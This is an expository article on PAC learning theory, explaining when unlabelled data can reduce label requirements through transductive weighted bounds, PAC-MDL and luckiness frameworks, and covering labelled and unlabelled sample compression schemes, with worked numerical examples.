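# Unlabelled data and sample compression in PAC learning: when unlabelled points help or hurt generalisation

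## PAC learning and the information in unlabelled points

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical model of learning from examples. A learning algorithm receives a finite sample of inputs, each with its correct label, and returns a rule for labelling new inputs. The model defines success precisely enough to calculate how many examples a learner needs. Valiant (1984) introduced the model in *A Theory of the Learnable* to study which concepts a machine can learn in a reasonable number of steps without being explicitly programmed.

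In many applications, labels are much scarcer than inputs. A hospital may hold a million scans, of which radiologists have labelled a few thousand. The rest are unlabelled points, which are inputs from the same source as the training examples but without labels. Semi-supervised learning is the attempt to use them. Theorists disagree about how many labels it can save, partly because they compare different things.

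### The PAC model

Let X be the set of possible inputs, each with a label, 0 or 1. Inputs arrive independently from a probability distribution D over X, which the learner does not know. D is the marginal distribution: it fixes how often each input turns up and ignores the labels. The labels come from a target, a fixed rule f that the learner does not know either. The error of a rule h is the probability that h mislabels a fresh input:

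error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], where x ~ D.

Thresholds on a line are among the simplest useful examples. The inputs are real numbers, such as the level of some protein in a patient's blood, and the threshold rule with cutoff t labels every input up to t as 1 and every input above it as 0. If the target has cutoff t and the learner returns cutoff s, the error is the probability that D assigns to the interval between s and t.

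*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives two reasons not to require perfect success from a learner. Finding the target exactly could require seeing every possible input, because a rare case may be the only one that separates two rules. Any random sample may also be unrepresentative by chance. The model therefore has an accuracy parameter ε and a confidence parameter δ, and the learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with error at most ε. It must do this for every marginal distribution and every target in the hypothesis class H, the set of rules under consideration. The number of labelled examples it needs is its label complexity. Most authors call this the sample complexity, but that term is ambiguous when some of the sample is unlabelled.

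The rules a learner can choose from must be restricted in some way. Otherwise, it could memorise the positive examples and label everything else 0. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) point out in *Understanding Machine Learning* that such a rule makes no mistakes on the sample but can still be wrong on half of all new inputs.

In the realisable setting, some rule in H fits all the labels. The agnostic setting does not assume this, so two patients with the same protein level may have different labels, and the learner only has to come within ε of the error of the best rule in H. A consistent learner returns a rule that fits every labelled example. In the realisable setting this amounts to empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses a rule in H with the fewest mistakes on the sample. A learner is proper if it always returns a rule in H, and improper if it may return a rule outside H.

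*Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) analyses the label complexity of thresholds for a learner that puts its cutoff at the largest input with label 1. This cutoff never exceeds the true cutoff t, so all errors lie between the two. If the interval ending at t with probability ε contains a sample point, the error is at most ε. (If less than ε lies below t, the error cannot exceed ε anyway.) The chance that m independent points all miss the interval is (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm), which is at most δ when m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 60 labels. A learner that may put its cutoff anywhere between the highest 1 and the lowest 0 can err on either side of t, and for this learner Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David obtain ln(2/δ)/ε, or 74 labels. The first learner's rule depends on at most one sample point, so it is a small example of a sample compression scheme, a method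 that keeps a few sample points and reconstructs from them a rule that fits the whole sample.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

The threshold argument relies on the order of the line, but a cruder argument works for any finite class. A rule with error above ε agrees with m labelled examples with probability at most e^(−εm). The chance that at least one such rule agrees with them all is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm), so (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε labels suffice for every consistent learner. This bound is infinite for thresholds, because there are infinitely many of them, yet 74 labels are enough, so the number of rules is evidently the wrong measure of how many labels a class needs.

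A threshold on the line labels each point 1 if it is at or below the cutoff and 0 otherwise. For five points at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, the labelling therefore depends only on how many points are at or below the cutoff. However many thresholds there are, they can produce only six of the 32 possible labellings of five points: 00000, 10000, 11000, 11100, 11110 and 11111, read from left to right.

A class shatters a set of points if its rules produce every possible labelling of the set. Thresholds shatter any single point but no pair, because no threshold gives 0 to the lower point and 1 to the higher. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters, so thresholds have VC dimension 1. Intervals on the line have dimension 2, and axis-parallel rectangles in the plane have dimension 4. The number of parameters does not reliably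 indicate the VC dimension, since one family of sine-shaped rules has a single parameter but infinite VC dimension.

The Sauer–Shelah bound, which Sauer, Shelah and Perles found independently, limits the number of labellings. A class of VC dimension d produces on m points at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

labellings, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to pick i points out of m. For m > d + 1 the sum is at most (em/d)^d, so the count grows like a polynomial in m and not like 2^m. With d = 1 and m = 5 the bound is 1 + 5 = 6, exactly the number that thresholds achieve. The usual proof goes by induction on m and establishes something stronger, that a class never produces more labellings than there are subsets it shatters. In the example these subsets are the empty set and the five single points.

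Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, showed that the VC dimension decides what is learnable. Apart from trivial cases and a mild technical condition, a class is learnable for all marginals if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and then any consistent proper learner succeeds with

max{(4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε)}

labels. The constants are generous. For thresholds with ε = δ = 0.05 the formula asks for 1,284 labels. Its dependence on ε also has a logarithmic factor too many, at least for the best possible learner: Steve Hanneke removed the factor in 2016 with an algorithm that needs only on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε labels, the bound against which Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, measure the worth of unlabelled data. In the agnostic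 setting the corresponding order is (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

No supervised learner can improve on Hanneke's order for all marginals, and the argument for this also limits how much unlabelled data can help. Blumer and colleagues place a uniform distribution on d points that the class shatters. Since every labelling of these points is possible, the labels in the sample give no information about the labels of the other points. Averaged over the targets, a learner with m labels therefore has an error of at least (d − m)/(2d), which is a quarter when m is half of d. Sharper versions, again with one fixed distribution on a shattered set, give the full order (d + log(1/δ))/ε for d ≥ 2. Because the distribution does not depend on the learner, Golovnev and colleagues conclude that a learner that knows it in advance needs just as many labels.

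### What the points reveal about the rules

Unlabelled inputs may be more useful under other marginal distributions. Suppose a learner has five unlabelled points at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9. It can sort the thresholds into six groups by how they split these points. Cutoffs 5 and 8 belong to the same group because no point lies between them. Cutoffs 2.5 and 5 disagree on two of the five points, 3 and 4, so a first estimate is that they would disagree on 40% of new inputs.

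The quantity behind this estimate is the disagreement distance between two rules g and h,

d_D(g, h) = Pr[g(x) ≠ h(x)], where x ~ D.

The distance between two different rules can be zero if they differ only where inputs never occur. For thresholds, the distance is the probability of the interval between the cutoffs, so the same two cutoffs may be close under one marginal and far apart under another. For example, the cutoffs 2 and 3 are at distance 0.1 when inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, but at distance nearly 1 when almost all inputs fall between 2 and 3. The distance can be estimated without labels, as the fraction of sample points on which the rules differ. When the VC dimension is finite, a large enough unlabelled sample gives good estimates for all pairs of rules at once.

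In the realisable setting, a rule's error is its disagreement distance from the target. Unlabelled points can therefore supply the distance between any two rules in the class. Ben-David and colleagues call these distances the "geometry" of the hypothesis space. Labels are still needed to locate the target in that space.

Under some marginals, the space has a small ε-cover, which is a set of rules such that every rule in the class is within disagreement distance ε of one of them. If no single input has positive probability, the five thresholds with cutoffs at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of the inputs form a 0.1-cover of all thresholds. If every input is the same point, two rules suffice for any ε, one for each label. For a class of VC dimension d, about (1/ε)^O(d) rules are always enough, but far fewer may suffice. A 1991 theorem of Benedek and Itai bounds the number of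 labels in terms of the size of the cover.

### What the points do not reveal about the target

The basic PAC model allows any target to be paired with any marginal distribution over inputs. Ben-David and colleagues write D_h for the learning problem with inputs drawn from a marginal D and labelled by a rule h in the class, and they allow every such pair. In the agnostic setting, they allow every way of attaching labels to inputs from D.

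Unlabelled points by themselves therefore never favour one target over another. The probability of drawing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 depends only on D, so it is the same for every target threshold, whether at 2.5 or in the wide gap between 4 and 9. To prefer a cutoff in the gap, the learner must also assume that labels tend to change where inputs are sparse.

Matthias Seeger gave a Bayesian version of this conclusion in 2000, which Mey and Loog (2020) recount in their survey, *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*. If one parameter determines the marginal distribution of the inputs, another determines how labels depend on inputs, and the two are independent under the prior, then unlabelled points do not change the posterior over the second parameter given the labelled sample.

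Mey and Loog warn that unlabelled points may still be useful in such a model, because a learner aims for low error, and error depends on the marginal as well as on the labelling. *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019) likewise argues that independence of the marginal and the labelling does not prove that knowing the marginal has no value.

To illustrate the difference with the five points, let the point at 1 have label 1 and the point at 9 have label 0, and leave the other three unlabelled. Four of the six labellings remain possible, with the cutoff after the first, second, third or fourth point. If the true cutoff comes right after the first point, a learner that places its cutoff in the wide gap after the fourth will disagree with the target on three of the five points. A cutoff at 2.5 gives at most two disagreements, whichever labelling is correct. The unlabelled points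 do not make any of the four labellings more probable, but they give a learner designed to limit its worst-case error a reason to choose 2.5 over the gap. A learner with only the two labelled examples has no such reason. Someone who believed that labels change at gaps would still choose the gap.

### Three learners and the question between them

A supervised learner receives only m labelled examples. A semi-supervised learner also receives a finite number n of unlabelled points from the same marginal, so its sample complexity is given by two functions of ε and δ, one for labelled examples and one for unlabelled points, as in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025). A known-distribution learner is an idealisation that receives m labelled examples and an exact description of D, as though it had unlimited unlabelled points.

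Papers use different names for this setting. Ben-David and colleagues call their learner semi-supervised, although it receives D itself, and describe this model as "utopian". Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart*, use the term distribution-fixed learning, and Golovnev and colleagues refer to distribution-dependent algorithms.

A semi-supervised learner can imitate a supervised learner by ignoring its unlabelled points, and a known-distribution learner can imitate a semi-supervised one by drawing as many unlabelled points as it needs from D. Any lower bound on the number of labels a known-distribution learner needs therefore also applies to semi-supervised learners. If knowing D exactly reduces the number of labels needed, a semi-supervised learner may achieve the same reduction, but only with enough unlabelled points. How many are enough is a separate problem.

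In the worst case over all marginals, letting unlabelled points guide the choice of rule does not change the order of magnitude of the number of labels needed. The shattered set shows this, because even a learner that knows the distribution has no such advantage there. The dispute is about how many labels can be saved on each individual marginal. A supervised learner also gets information about the marginal from the inputs in its labelled examples. Golovnev and colleagues give the extreme case of a marginal D concentrated on a single point, where ERM needs one label and no prior knowledge of D. A small cover therefore doesn't prove that knowing the marginal saves labels. The question is whether a single supervised learner, used for all marginals, can match known-distribution learners that are each built for one of them.

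Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) report a widespread belief that unlabelled data only marginally reduces the number of labels needed unless the target and distribution satisfy some compatibility assumption. The title of their paper, *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, suggests that they disagree. A more basic question is whether the learner may use the unlabelled points to choose a rule at all. The standard guarantees apply to a hypothesis class that the learner fixes before it sees any data, and a learner that ranks or discards rules after looking at the unlabelled points appears to break that condition.

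## Why hypotheses may be ranked after seeing the unlabelled points

A learner that picks its hypothesis class after seeing labels can easily get a worthless guarantee. Suppose it memorises the positive scans among 100 labelled ones, labels everything else 0, and then takes this single rule as its whole class. The finite-class bound then gives an error of at most 3% at 95% confidence, however bad the rule is on new scans. The bound relies on a bad rule being unlikely to match 100 labels by luck, but this rule matches them because the learner built it to do so.

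Unlabelled points do not allow this kind of cheating, because they do not show which rules will agree with the labels. A learner may therefore use them to rank rules, as long as it finishes before it sees any labels. The proof is simplest for transduction, where the learner has to predict the labels of a given finite set of points and does not need a general rule.

### A proof for a finite pool

Take a pool of N = m + u points. They can be any points at all, and they need not come from a probability distribution. Each has a true label, which is fixed but unknown. Learning then takes place in three steps:

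1. The learner inspects the whole pool and gives every possible labelling g of it a weight w(g) ≥ 0. The weights add up to at most 1, and the more promising labellings get more weight.
2. A random draw selects m of the points, with every set of m equally likely, and the learner sees their labels.
3. The learner picks a labelling that fits all m revealed labels and uses it to predict the other u.

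Consider a labelling g that is wrong on k points of the pool. It fits all the revealed labels only if all k of these points are among the u whose labels stay hidden. The first is hidden with probability u/N. If it is, the second is hidden with probability (u − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. No factor exceeds u/N, so

Pr[g fits] = (u/N) × (u − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (u − k + 1)/(N − k + 1) ≤ (u/N)^k.

Now call g bad if it has so many errors that (u/N)^k ≤ w(g)δ. Each bad labelling fits with probability at most w(g)δ. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of these numbers, which is at most δ because the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every labelling that fits the revealed labels has fewer than

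[ln(1/w(g)) + ln(1/δ)] / ln(N/u)

errors, all of them on hidden points.

The proof treats the weights as fixed numbers and does not rely on how they were chosen. In effect, the weights divide the permitted failure probability δ among the labellings. A learner can base them on clusters, gaps or a hunch, and the guarantee holds even if the hunch is wrong. The guarantee also does not require the true labelling to belong to any particular class.

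The learner must ignore which points the draw selects, as well as their labels, when it sets the weights. Suppose that every true label is 1, and that the learner puts all its weight on the labelling that gives 1 to exactly the selected points and 0 to the others. This labelling fits the selected points perfectly but is wrong on all u hidden points, even though the learner chose it without seeing any labels. A learner that receives its labelled and unlabelled points separately should therefore mix their inputs before it sets the weights.

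### What a good or bad guess does to the guarantee

Suppose a hospital knows the level of some protein in 1,000 patients, no two of them equal, and can afford to test 100 randomly drawn patients for a disease. Then m = 100 and u = 900, and the doctors choose δ = 0.05. Thresholds can label 1,000 distinct points in 1,001 ways. If the doctors give each of these labellings the weight 1/1,001, a labelling that fits all 100 test results has fewer than

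ln(1,001/0.05) / ln(1,000/900) = 94.01

errors. This allows at most 94 errors among the 900 untested patients, or about 10%.

Now suppose the protein levels have one wide gap, and the doctors suspect the disease begins there. Before any test results arrive, they give weight 1/2 to the labelling that changes at the gap and divide the other half equally among the remaining 1,000 labellings. If the gap labelling fits all 100 results, the formula gives ln(2/0.05)/ln(1,000/900) = 35.01, so that labelling has at most 35 errors, or about 4%.

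If any result contradicts the gap labelling, the doctors must choose another threshold. Each of the others has weight 1/2,000, so the wrong guess has raised the limit from 94 errors to 100, or about 11%. Putting all the weight on the gap labelling would have lowered its limit from 35 to 28, but left the doctors with no guarantee for any other labelling. Using the exact product instead of (u/N)^k lowers the limits only slightly, from 94 to 89 and from 35 to 34.

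The 95% confidence is the probability, before the draw, that no labelling with more errors than its limit will fit the results. This differs from the probability that the gap labelling has at most 35 errors given that it did fit, which also depends on how plausible that labelling was to begin with.

### Noisy labels and fresh inputs

The example assumes that some labelling fits perfectly. In the agnostic setting, the learner also has to consider labellings that get some revealed labels wrong. If g has k errors in the pool, the probability that exactly r of them are among the revealed points is

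C(k, r) × C(N − k, m − r) / C(N, m),

which is the hypergeometric distribution. A weighted union bound works here too. Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir (2004), in *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms*, derive a simple version of the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of every labelling on the hidden points exceeds its error rate on the revealed points by at most

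√[ (N/u) × ((u + 1)/u) × (ln(1/w(g)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ].

For the hospital, this margin is 14 percentage points at weight 1/2 and 23 points at weight 1/1,001. Both are much wider than for a perfect fit because the error bound now shrinks only with the square root of m.

A PAC learner must also predict labels for inputs outside the pool. If the extra unlabelled points are independent of the labelled sample, the learner can set its weights from the extra points alone. The labelled sample is then still m independent draws from D, so a rule with error above ε fits it with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. A rule with weight 1/2 that fits 100 labels has an error of at most 3.6% on fresh inputs, again at 95% confidence. This is the ordinary "Occam's razor" bound for rules with weights fixed in advance, and the learner uses the unlabelled points only to choose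 the weights. Langford (2005) proves that the bound cannot be improved without extra information.

### From transduction to description length

Vladimir Vapnik formulated transduction in a 1982 book. He argued that it makes little sense to solve a problem by first solving a harder one, so someone who needs the labels of 900 patients should not have to find a rule for all possible patients. He also noticed that any class is effectively finite on a finite pool, since N points have at most 2^N labellings. His error bound used the exact hypergeometric probabilities and gave every labelling the same weight. Derbeko and colleagues describe it as rather tight but hard to interpret, because a computer has to tabulate it.

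*Structural Risk Minimization over Data-Dependent Hierarchies* (John Shawe-Taylor, Peter Bartlett, Robert Williamson and Martin Anthony, 1998) applies a related idea to supervised learning. A supervised learner does not see its test points, but the standard proof of the VC bound uses a hypothetical second sample, the "ghost sample", and bounds the probability that a rule fits the first sample while making many errors on the second. The two samples together act like the pool. The paper introduces a "luckiness" function that scores each rule on the inputs of a sample. For example, it can give a high score to a linear boundary that stays far from all of them. The bound for the chosen rule is tighter when fewer labellings score at least as high. The learner gets a strong guarantee only if it is lucky enough to find a high-scoring rule consistent with its labels.

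The learner can compute the scores only on its actual sample, but the proof needs them on both samples. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues therefore require that a rule's luckiness on the first sample reliably limits the number of equally lucky labellings on the two together. A transductive learner sees the whole pool, so it doesn't need this condition. *Algorithmic Luckiness*, by Herbrich and Williamson (2002), later refined the framework for a fixed learning algorithm, so that the proof has to cover only the functions this algorithm could have learned, not every rule in the class.

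Blum and Langford (2003), in *PAC-MDL Bounds* (MDL stands for minimum description length), expressed the same trade-off as a communication game. A sender and a receiver both have the pool, but only the sender knows the labels. The sender transmits a message from which the receiver can reconstruct a labelling, and the bound depends on the message's length in bits. Because the receiver already has the points, the sender can use any pattern in them to shorten the message.

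Kraft's inequality connects message lengths with weights. If no message is the beginning of another, so that the receiver always knows where a message ends, the sum of 2^(−length) over all messages is at most 1. A message of b bits therefore corresponds to a weight of 2^(−b). In the hospital example, the gap labelling takes one bit, and under equal weights each threshold takes about ten. Every extra bit adds ln 2/ln(1,000/900), about 6.6, to the permitted number of errors. Blum and Langford show that several standard bounds, including those based on the VC dimension, fit into this scheme. By the Sauer–Shelah bound, a class of VC dimension d needs at most about d log₂(eN/d) bits to identify any of its labellings of the pool.

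Banerjee and Langford (2004), in *An Objective Evaluation Criterion for Clustering*, applied the bound to real text. They clustered the whole pool without using labels, then gave each cluster the most common label among its labelled members, so the message has to state only one label per cluster. One dataset contained about 3,000 posts from internet discussion groups on atheism, baseball and space, half of them labelled. Always predicting the same group would be wrong two thirds of the time. With three clusters, the best of ten runs of a clustering algorithm from random starting points gave an error bound of 4.93% at 90% confidence. This bound would be valid if they had fixed the starting point in advance. Because they used the labels to pick the best run, the message also had to identify that run, which raised the bound to 5.46%.

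The same algorithm did much worse on three groups that all discussed computers. Its best error bound was 31%, or 32.2% after correcting for the choice among ten runs. The clusters matched the labels less well there, and the bound reflected this without requiring any prior assumption about the match.

Derbeko and colleagues made the order of events explicit in their PAC-Bayesian bounds, where the weights form a prior distribution over rules. In supervised learning, the learner must normally fix the prior before it sees the data. A transductive learner can fix it after studying the pool, which lets it concentrate the weight on far fewer labellings. In one of their constructions, the learner divides the pool into one cluster, then two, and so on up to c clusters. It splits the weight equally among these c clusterings, then splits each clustering's share equally among the 2^τ ways to label its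 τ clusters. With c = 10, every labelling of the two-cluster version has weight 1/40. If such a labelling fits all 100 of the hospital's results, the pool argument gives a bound of 63 errors, or 7%. That is weaker than the bound of 35 errors for a single favourite, but the doctors no longer have to guess the number of clusters or which cluster has the disease. Another construction gives more weight to labellings that a few sample points determine, as in sample compression.

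### Is transduction a distinct form of inference?

Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni brought transduction to philosophers' attention in their book *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). In *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009), they describe it as a method that uses information beyond the labelled data, including which cases have come up for classification. They suggest that people sometimes reason this way, which could explain some behaviour that others have interpreted as inconsistent or irrational.

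Suppose a person knows that the point at 1 has label 1 and the point at 9 has label 0, and always draws the line in the widest gap between neighbouring points. If the points to be classified are 2, 3 and 4, the widest gap is between 4 and 9, so the person gives 4 the label 1. If they are 4, 5 and 7, the widest gap is between 1 and 4, so 4 gets the label 0. The labelled examples are the same both times, so the two answers look contradictory to an observer who expects people to learn a rule from those examples and then apply it.

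Harman and Kulkarni also think transduction may offer an account of a kind of moral particularism, roughly the view that people can judge particular cases without relying on general moral principles.

Thagard (2009), in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, distinguishes two features that Harman and Kulkarni present as new. One is that transduction goes directly from old cases to new ones without a general rule. Thagard notes that John Stuart Mill described such inferences in the nineteenth century. Bertrand Russell later argued that inferring Socrates's mortality directly from the deaths of other men is safer than inferring it from "all men are mortal", because the general claim is less probable than the particular one. Vapnik advises against solving a harder problem on the way to an easier one for a similar reason.

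The other feature is the use of information about the new cases. Thagard agrees that this is novel and knew of no psychological theory of concept learning that included it. As further examples of inference without rules, Thagard mentions neural networks and the theory that people store concepts as collections of remembered cases. Harman and Kulkarni doubt these examples. They reply that a fixed network and a nearest-neighbour method each define a function from features to classes, and that such a function is a rule.

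The pool argument supports Thagard's emphasis on the new cases. The gap labelling gets the same limit of 35 errors whether the doctors think of it as a threshold rule or as a list of 1,000 labels, so the guarantee does not depend on having a rule. A semi-supervised learner that sets its weights from unlabelled points can still return a general rule. A supervised learner cannot adapt its weights to those points.

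### A valid bound need not be a better one

Ben-David and colleagues objected in 2008 that no known transductive bound was strictly better than the supervised ones. They called Vapnik's bounds almost identical to supervised bounds. Ran El-Yaniv and Dmitry Pechyony had proved a bound that lets the learner choose its hypothesis class after seeing the unlabelled points, but they had not shown that choosing it then could be an advantage.

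The hospital example illustrates the objection. Suppose the true labelling is a threshold. Any other threshold is then wrong on an unbroken run of patients on one side of the true cutoff. If a threshold that fits the test results has k or more errors, the k patients nearest to the cutoff on that side must all have gone untested. This has probability at most (900/1,000)^k for each side, or 2 × 0.9^k in all, which is below 0.05 once k reaches 36. So with probability at least 0.95, every threshold that fits the results has at most 35 errors, whether or not it passes through the gap.

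The doctors obtained this same limit by guessing correctly, but they could have obtained it without guessing. The equal-weight limit of 94 was high because the union bound added up 1,001 failure probabilities without accounting for the heavy overlap between the failures. The order of the points on the line is the kind of extra information that Langford's result allows for. A supervised learner can use this order too, so the threshold bound of ln(2/δ)/ε labels gives an error of at most 3.7% for 100 labels.

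Derbeko and colleagues concede that their results suggest transduction does not give a faster learning rate as m grows, but they believe their clustering bounds can be tighter than any known bound for a specific, effective supervised algorithm. In the realisable setting, later worst-case lower bounds confirm that transduction has no general advantage, since supervised learners that ignore the unlabelled points match these bounds.

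Weights can matter more when the class is rich. In the extreme case, the doctors consider all 2^1,000 labellings of the pool possible. Equal weights then give no guarantee, because whatever the test results, some labelling fits them but is wrong on all 900 other patients. A labelling with weight 1/2 still has a limit of 35 errors if it fits the results. But if the true labels were coin flips, it would fit all 100 test results with probability 2^(−100), so the doctors could almost never use this guarantee.

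How often they can use it depends on how well the favoured labelling matches the real disease, and the theorem assumes nothing about that. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner that uses the pool will outperform one that ignores it. Mey and Loog describe a 2018 result by Jesse Krijthe and Marco Loog for a broad family of classifiers. Under mild conditions, there is always a possible labelling of the unlabelled points on which the semi-supervised learner does worse than its supervised counterpart.

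## Sample compression: hypotheses specified by a few sample points

A message of bounded length can specify only finitely many rules, but a class like the thresholds on a line contains infinitely many. A single sample point can specify a threshold exactly: "Put the cutoff at this patient's protein level" is a complete description, whatever real number the level is. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* to explain why a few examples can be a more powerful description than a few bits.

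Sample compression is the study of rules determined by a few of the sample's points. Some compression methods discard the labels of the points they keep and still recover every label in the sample, so it may seem that unlabelled points can replace labels.

### Compressor and reconstructor

Littlestone and Warmuth (1986), in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*, introduced the idea in an unpublished manuscript, and Floyd and Warmuth (1995), in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, developed it. A sample compression scheme for a class H consists of two functions, which are both fixed before any data arrive:

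- The compressor takes a labelled sample of any length that some rule in H fits. It outputs at most k of the examples, and in some schemes also a string of b bits called side information.
- The reconstructor takes only this output and returns a rule. The rule must give the correct label to every point of the original sample, including those the compressor dropped.

The numbers k and b may depend on the class but not on the length of the sample. Some authors define the size of the scheme as k and others as k + b. Like a learner, a scheme is proper if it always returns a rule in H.

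Floyd and Warmuth illustrate the definition with axis-parallel rectangles in the plane. Suppose a disease occurs exactly when a patient's protein level and temperature both lie within certain ranges, so the ill patients are those inside some rectangle. From 1,000 tested patients, the compressor keeps at most four: the ill patients with the lowest and highest protein levels and the lowest and highest temperatures. The reconstructor returns the smallest rectangle that contains them.

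This rectangle contains every ill patient in the sample, because none lies beyond the extremes. The true rectangle contains the four retained patients, so it also contains the smallest rectangle around them. No healthy patient lies inside the true rectangle, so none lies inside the smallest one. If nobody in the sample is ill, the compressor keeps nothing and the reconstructor labels every input 0.

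Several practical learning methods compress in this sense. Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, give the example of the support vector machine, whose boundary depends only on the training points closest to it.

### The error bound

A compression scheme is also a learner. It compresses its labelled sample, reconstructs a rule and returns it. Littlestone and Warmuth proved that such a learner succeeds in the PAC model. The difficulty is that the rule depends on the sample, so its fit to all m labels is not a test of a rule chosen in advance.

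The proof avoids this problem by fixing positions in the sample, such as the 17th, 203rd, 590th and 871st of 1,000 examples. The rule that the reconstructor would return given exactly these four examples depends on no others, so the other 996 are independent of it. If the rule's error exceeds ε, it fits all 996 with probability at most (1 − ε)^996 ≤ e^(−996ε).

The compressor chooses the positions after it has seen the whole sample, so the proof has to allow for every choice it could make. There are C(m, i) ways to retain i examples and 2^b possible strings of side information. Adding up the failure probabilities gives the bound in the form that Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, state it:

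Pr[error > ε] ≤ 2^b × Σ C(m, i) e^(−ε(m − i)), where i runs from 0 to k.

For the rectangle, k = 4 and b = 0. With m = 1,000, there are 41,417,124,750 ways to retain four examples, and the smaller sets add less than 0.5% to the sum. The right-hand side falls to 0.05 at ε ≈ 0.028, so with 95% confidence the reconstructed rectangle mislabels at most about 2.8% of new patients.

If a single rule fixed in advance fitted all 1,000 labels, its error would be at most 0.3%. The rest of the 2.8% bound comes from the choice among 41 billion sets, which is equivalent to a message of about 35 bits in the PAC-MDL bounds. The bound is still far better than the general formula of Blumer and colleagues, which requires about 10,000 labels to guarantee the same error for a class of VC dimension 4.

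As with thresholds, a geometric argument gives a tighter bound. The reconstructed rectangle lies inside the true one, so every error falls in one of four strips along the true rectangle's sides. Bounding the probability of each strip separately shows that the error exceeds ε with probability at most 4e^(−εm/4), which gives an error of at most 1.8%. The compression bound is looser because its union bound again ignores overlap.

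Solved for m, the compression bound asks for on the order of

(k log(1/ε) + b + log(1/δ)) / ε

labels. Cai and colleagues note that the factor log(1/ε) disappears for stable schemes, in which deleting examples that the compressor did not retain leaves the reconstructed rule unchanged. The rectangle scheme is stable, because only the extreme patients affect it.

Compression also works in the agnostic setting. The compressor finds a rule in H with the fewest mistakes on the sample, sets aside the examples that this rule gets wrong, and compresses the rest. The reconstructed rule labels all of those remaining examples correctly, so it makes no more mistakes on the full sample than the best rule in H.

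### Dropping the labels of the retained points

The rectangle scheme retains only ill patients, so the compressor can delete their labels and the reconstructor will still return the same rectangle. A scheme whose compressor passes on points without labels is called an unlabelled compression scheme. Thresholds have one of size 1, because the largest input with label 1 fixes the cutoff. *2 Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (2015) shows that every class of VC dimension 1 has an unlabelled scheme of size 1.

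*Unlabeled Compression Schemes Exceeding the VC-dimension* (Pálvölgyi and Tardos, 2018) describes the simplest unlabelled scheme for the class of all 2^k labellings of k points. The compressor keeps exactly the points with label 1, and the reconstructor gives label 1 to the points it receives and 0 to all others. The retained set therefore encodes the labelling, even though it contains no labels.

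Keeping the labels can make the retained set smaller. For two points a and b with all four labellings possible, one labelled example is enough:

| Labels of a and b | Retained example |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | a with label 0 |
| 1, 1 | a with label 1 |
| 0, 1 | b with label 1 |
| 1, 0 | b with label 0 |

Without labels, a compressor that may keep at most one point has only three outputs (nothing, a or b) for the four labellings of a and b. *Measurability Aspects of the Compactness Theorem for Sample Compression Schemes* (2012) explains the general case. If a class shatters k + 1 points, those points have 2^(k+1) labellings but only 2^(k+1) − 1 subsets with at most k points, so no unlabelled scheme of size k exists. The size of an unlabelled scheme is therefore at least the VC dimension d. For labelled schemes without side information, Floyd and Warmuth proved a weaker lower bound of d/5 for every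 class and showed that some classes need d.

### Maximum classes and the pentagon

A class of VC dimension d is a maximum class if it has as many labellings as the Sauer–Shelah bound permits, namely one for each subset of at most d points. For example, thresholds on the points 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 give six labellings, and these points have six subsets of at most one point.

Kuzmin and Warmuth (2007), in *Unlabeled Compression Schemes for Maximum Classes*, proposed matching rules and subsets one to one. For thresholds, each rule goes with the highest point it labels 1, and 00000 goes with the empty set. The compressor may receive only some of the points and can keep only those, so Kuzmin and Warmuth also require that, for every sample, exactly one of the rules that fit it has its matching subset inside the sample. Suppose the sample consists of point 2 with label 1 and point 4 with label 0. The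 rules 11000 and 11100 both fit. Their subsets are {2} and {3}, and only point 2 is in the sample, so the compressor keeps point 2.

Pálvölgyi and Tardos report that the original proof for maximum classes seems to contain an error. The theorem still holds, because Chalopin, Chepoi and colleagues (2018) found a new construction of size d in *Unlabeled sample compression schemes and corner peelings for ample and maximum classes*. *Unlabelled Sample Compression Schemes for Intersection-Closed Classes and Extremal Classes* (2022) extends this construction to some extremal classes. An extremal class has exactly as many labellings as there are sets it shatters, so every maximum class is extremal. Moran and Warmuth (2015) had already constructed labelled schemes of size d for all extremal classes in *Labeled compression schemes for extremal classes*.

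Kuzmin and Warmuth also conjectured that every class of VC dimension d, maximum or not, has an unlabelled scheme of size d. Pálvölgyi and Tardos refuted this with a class on the five corners of a regular pentagon. Its ten rules each label some four consecutive corners 1, 0, 0, 1 and give the fifth corner either label. All four pairs of labels occur on any two corners. Exactly seven of the eight labellings occur on any three corners, because 000 never occurs on three consecutive corners and 111 never occurs on any other three. The VC dimension is therefore 2.

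Suppose this class had an unlabelled scheme of size 2. Three corners have seven possible labellings and seven subsets of at most two points. Different labellings need different subsets, so the compressor must use every subset, and any two of the seven reconstructed rules must disagree on at least one of the three corners.

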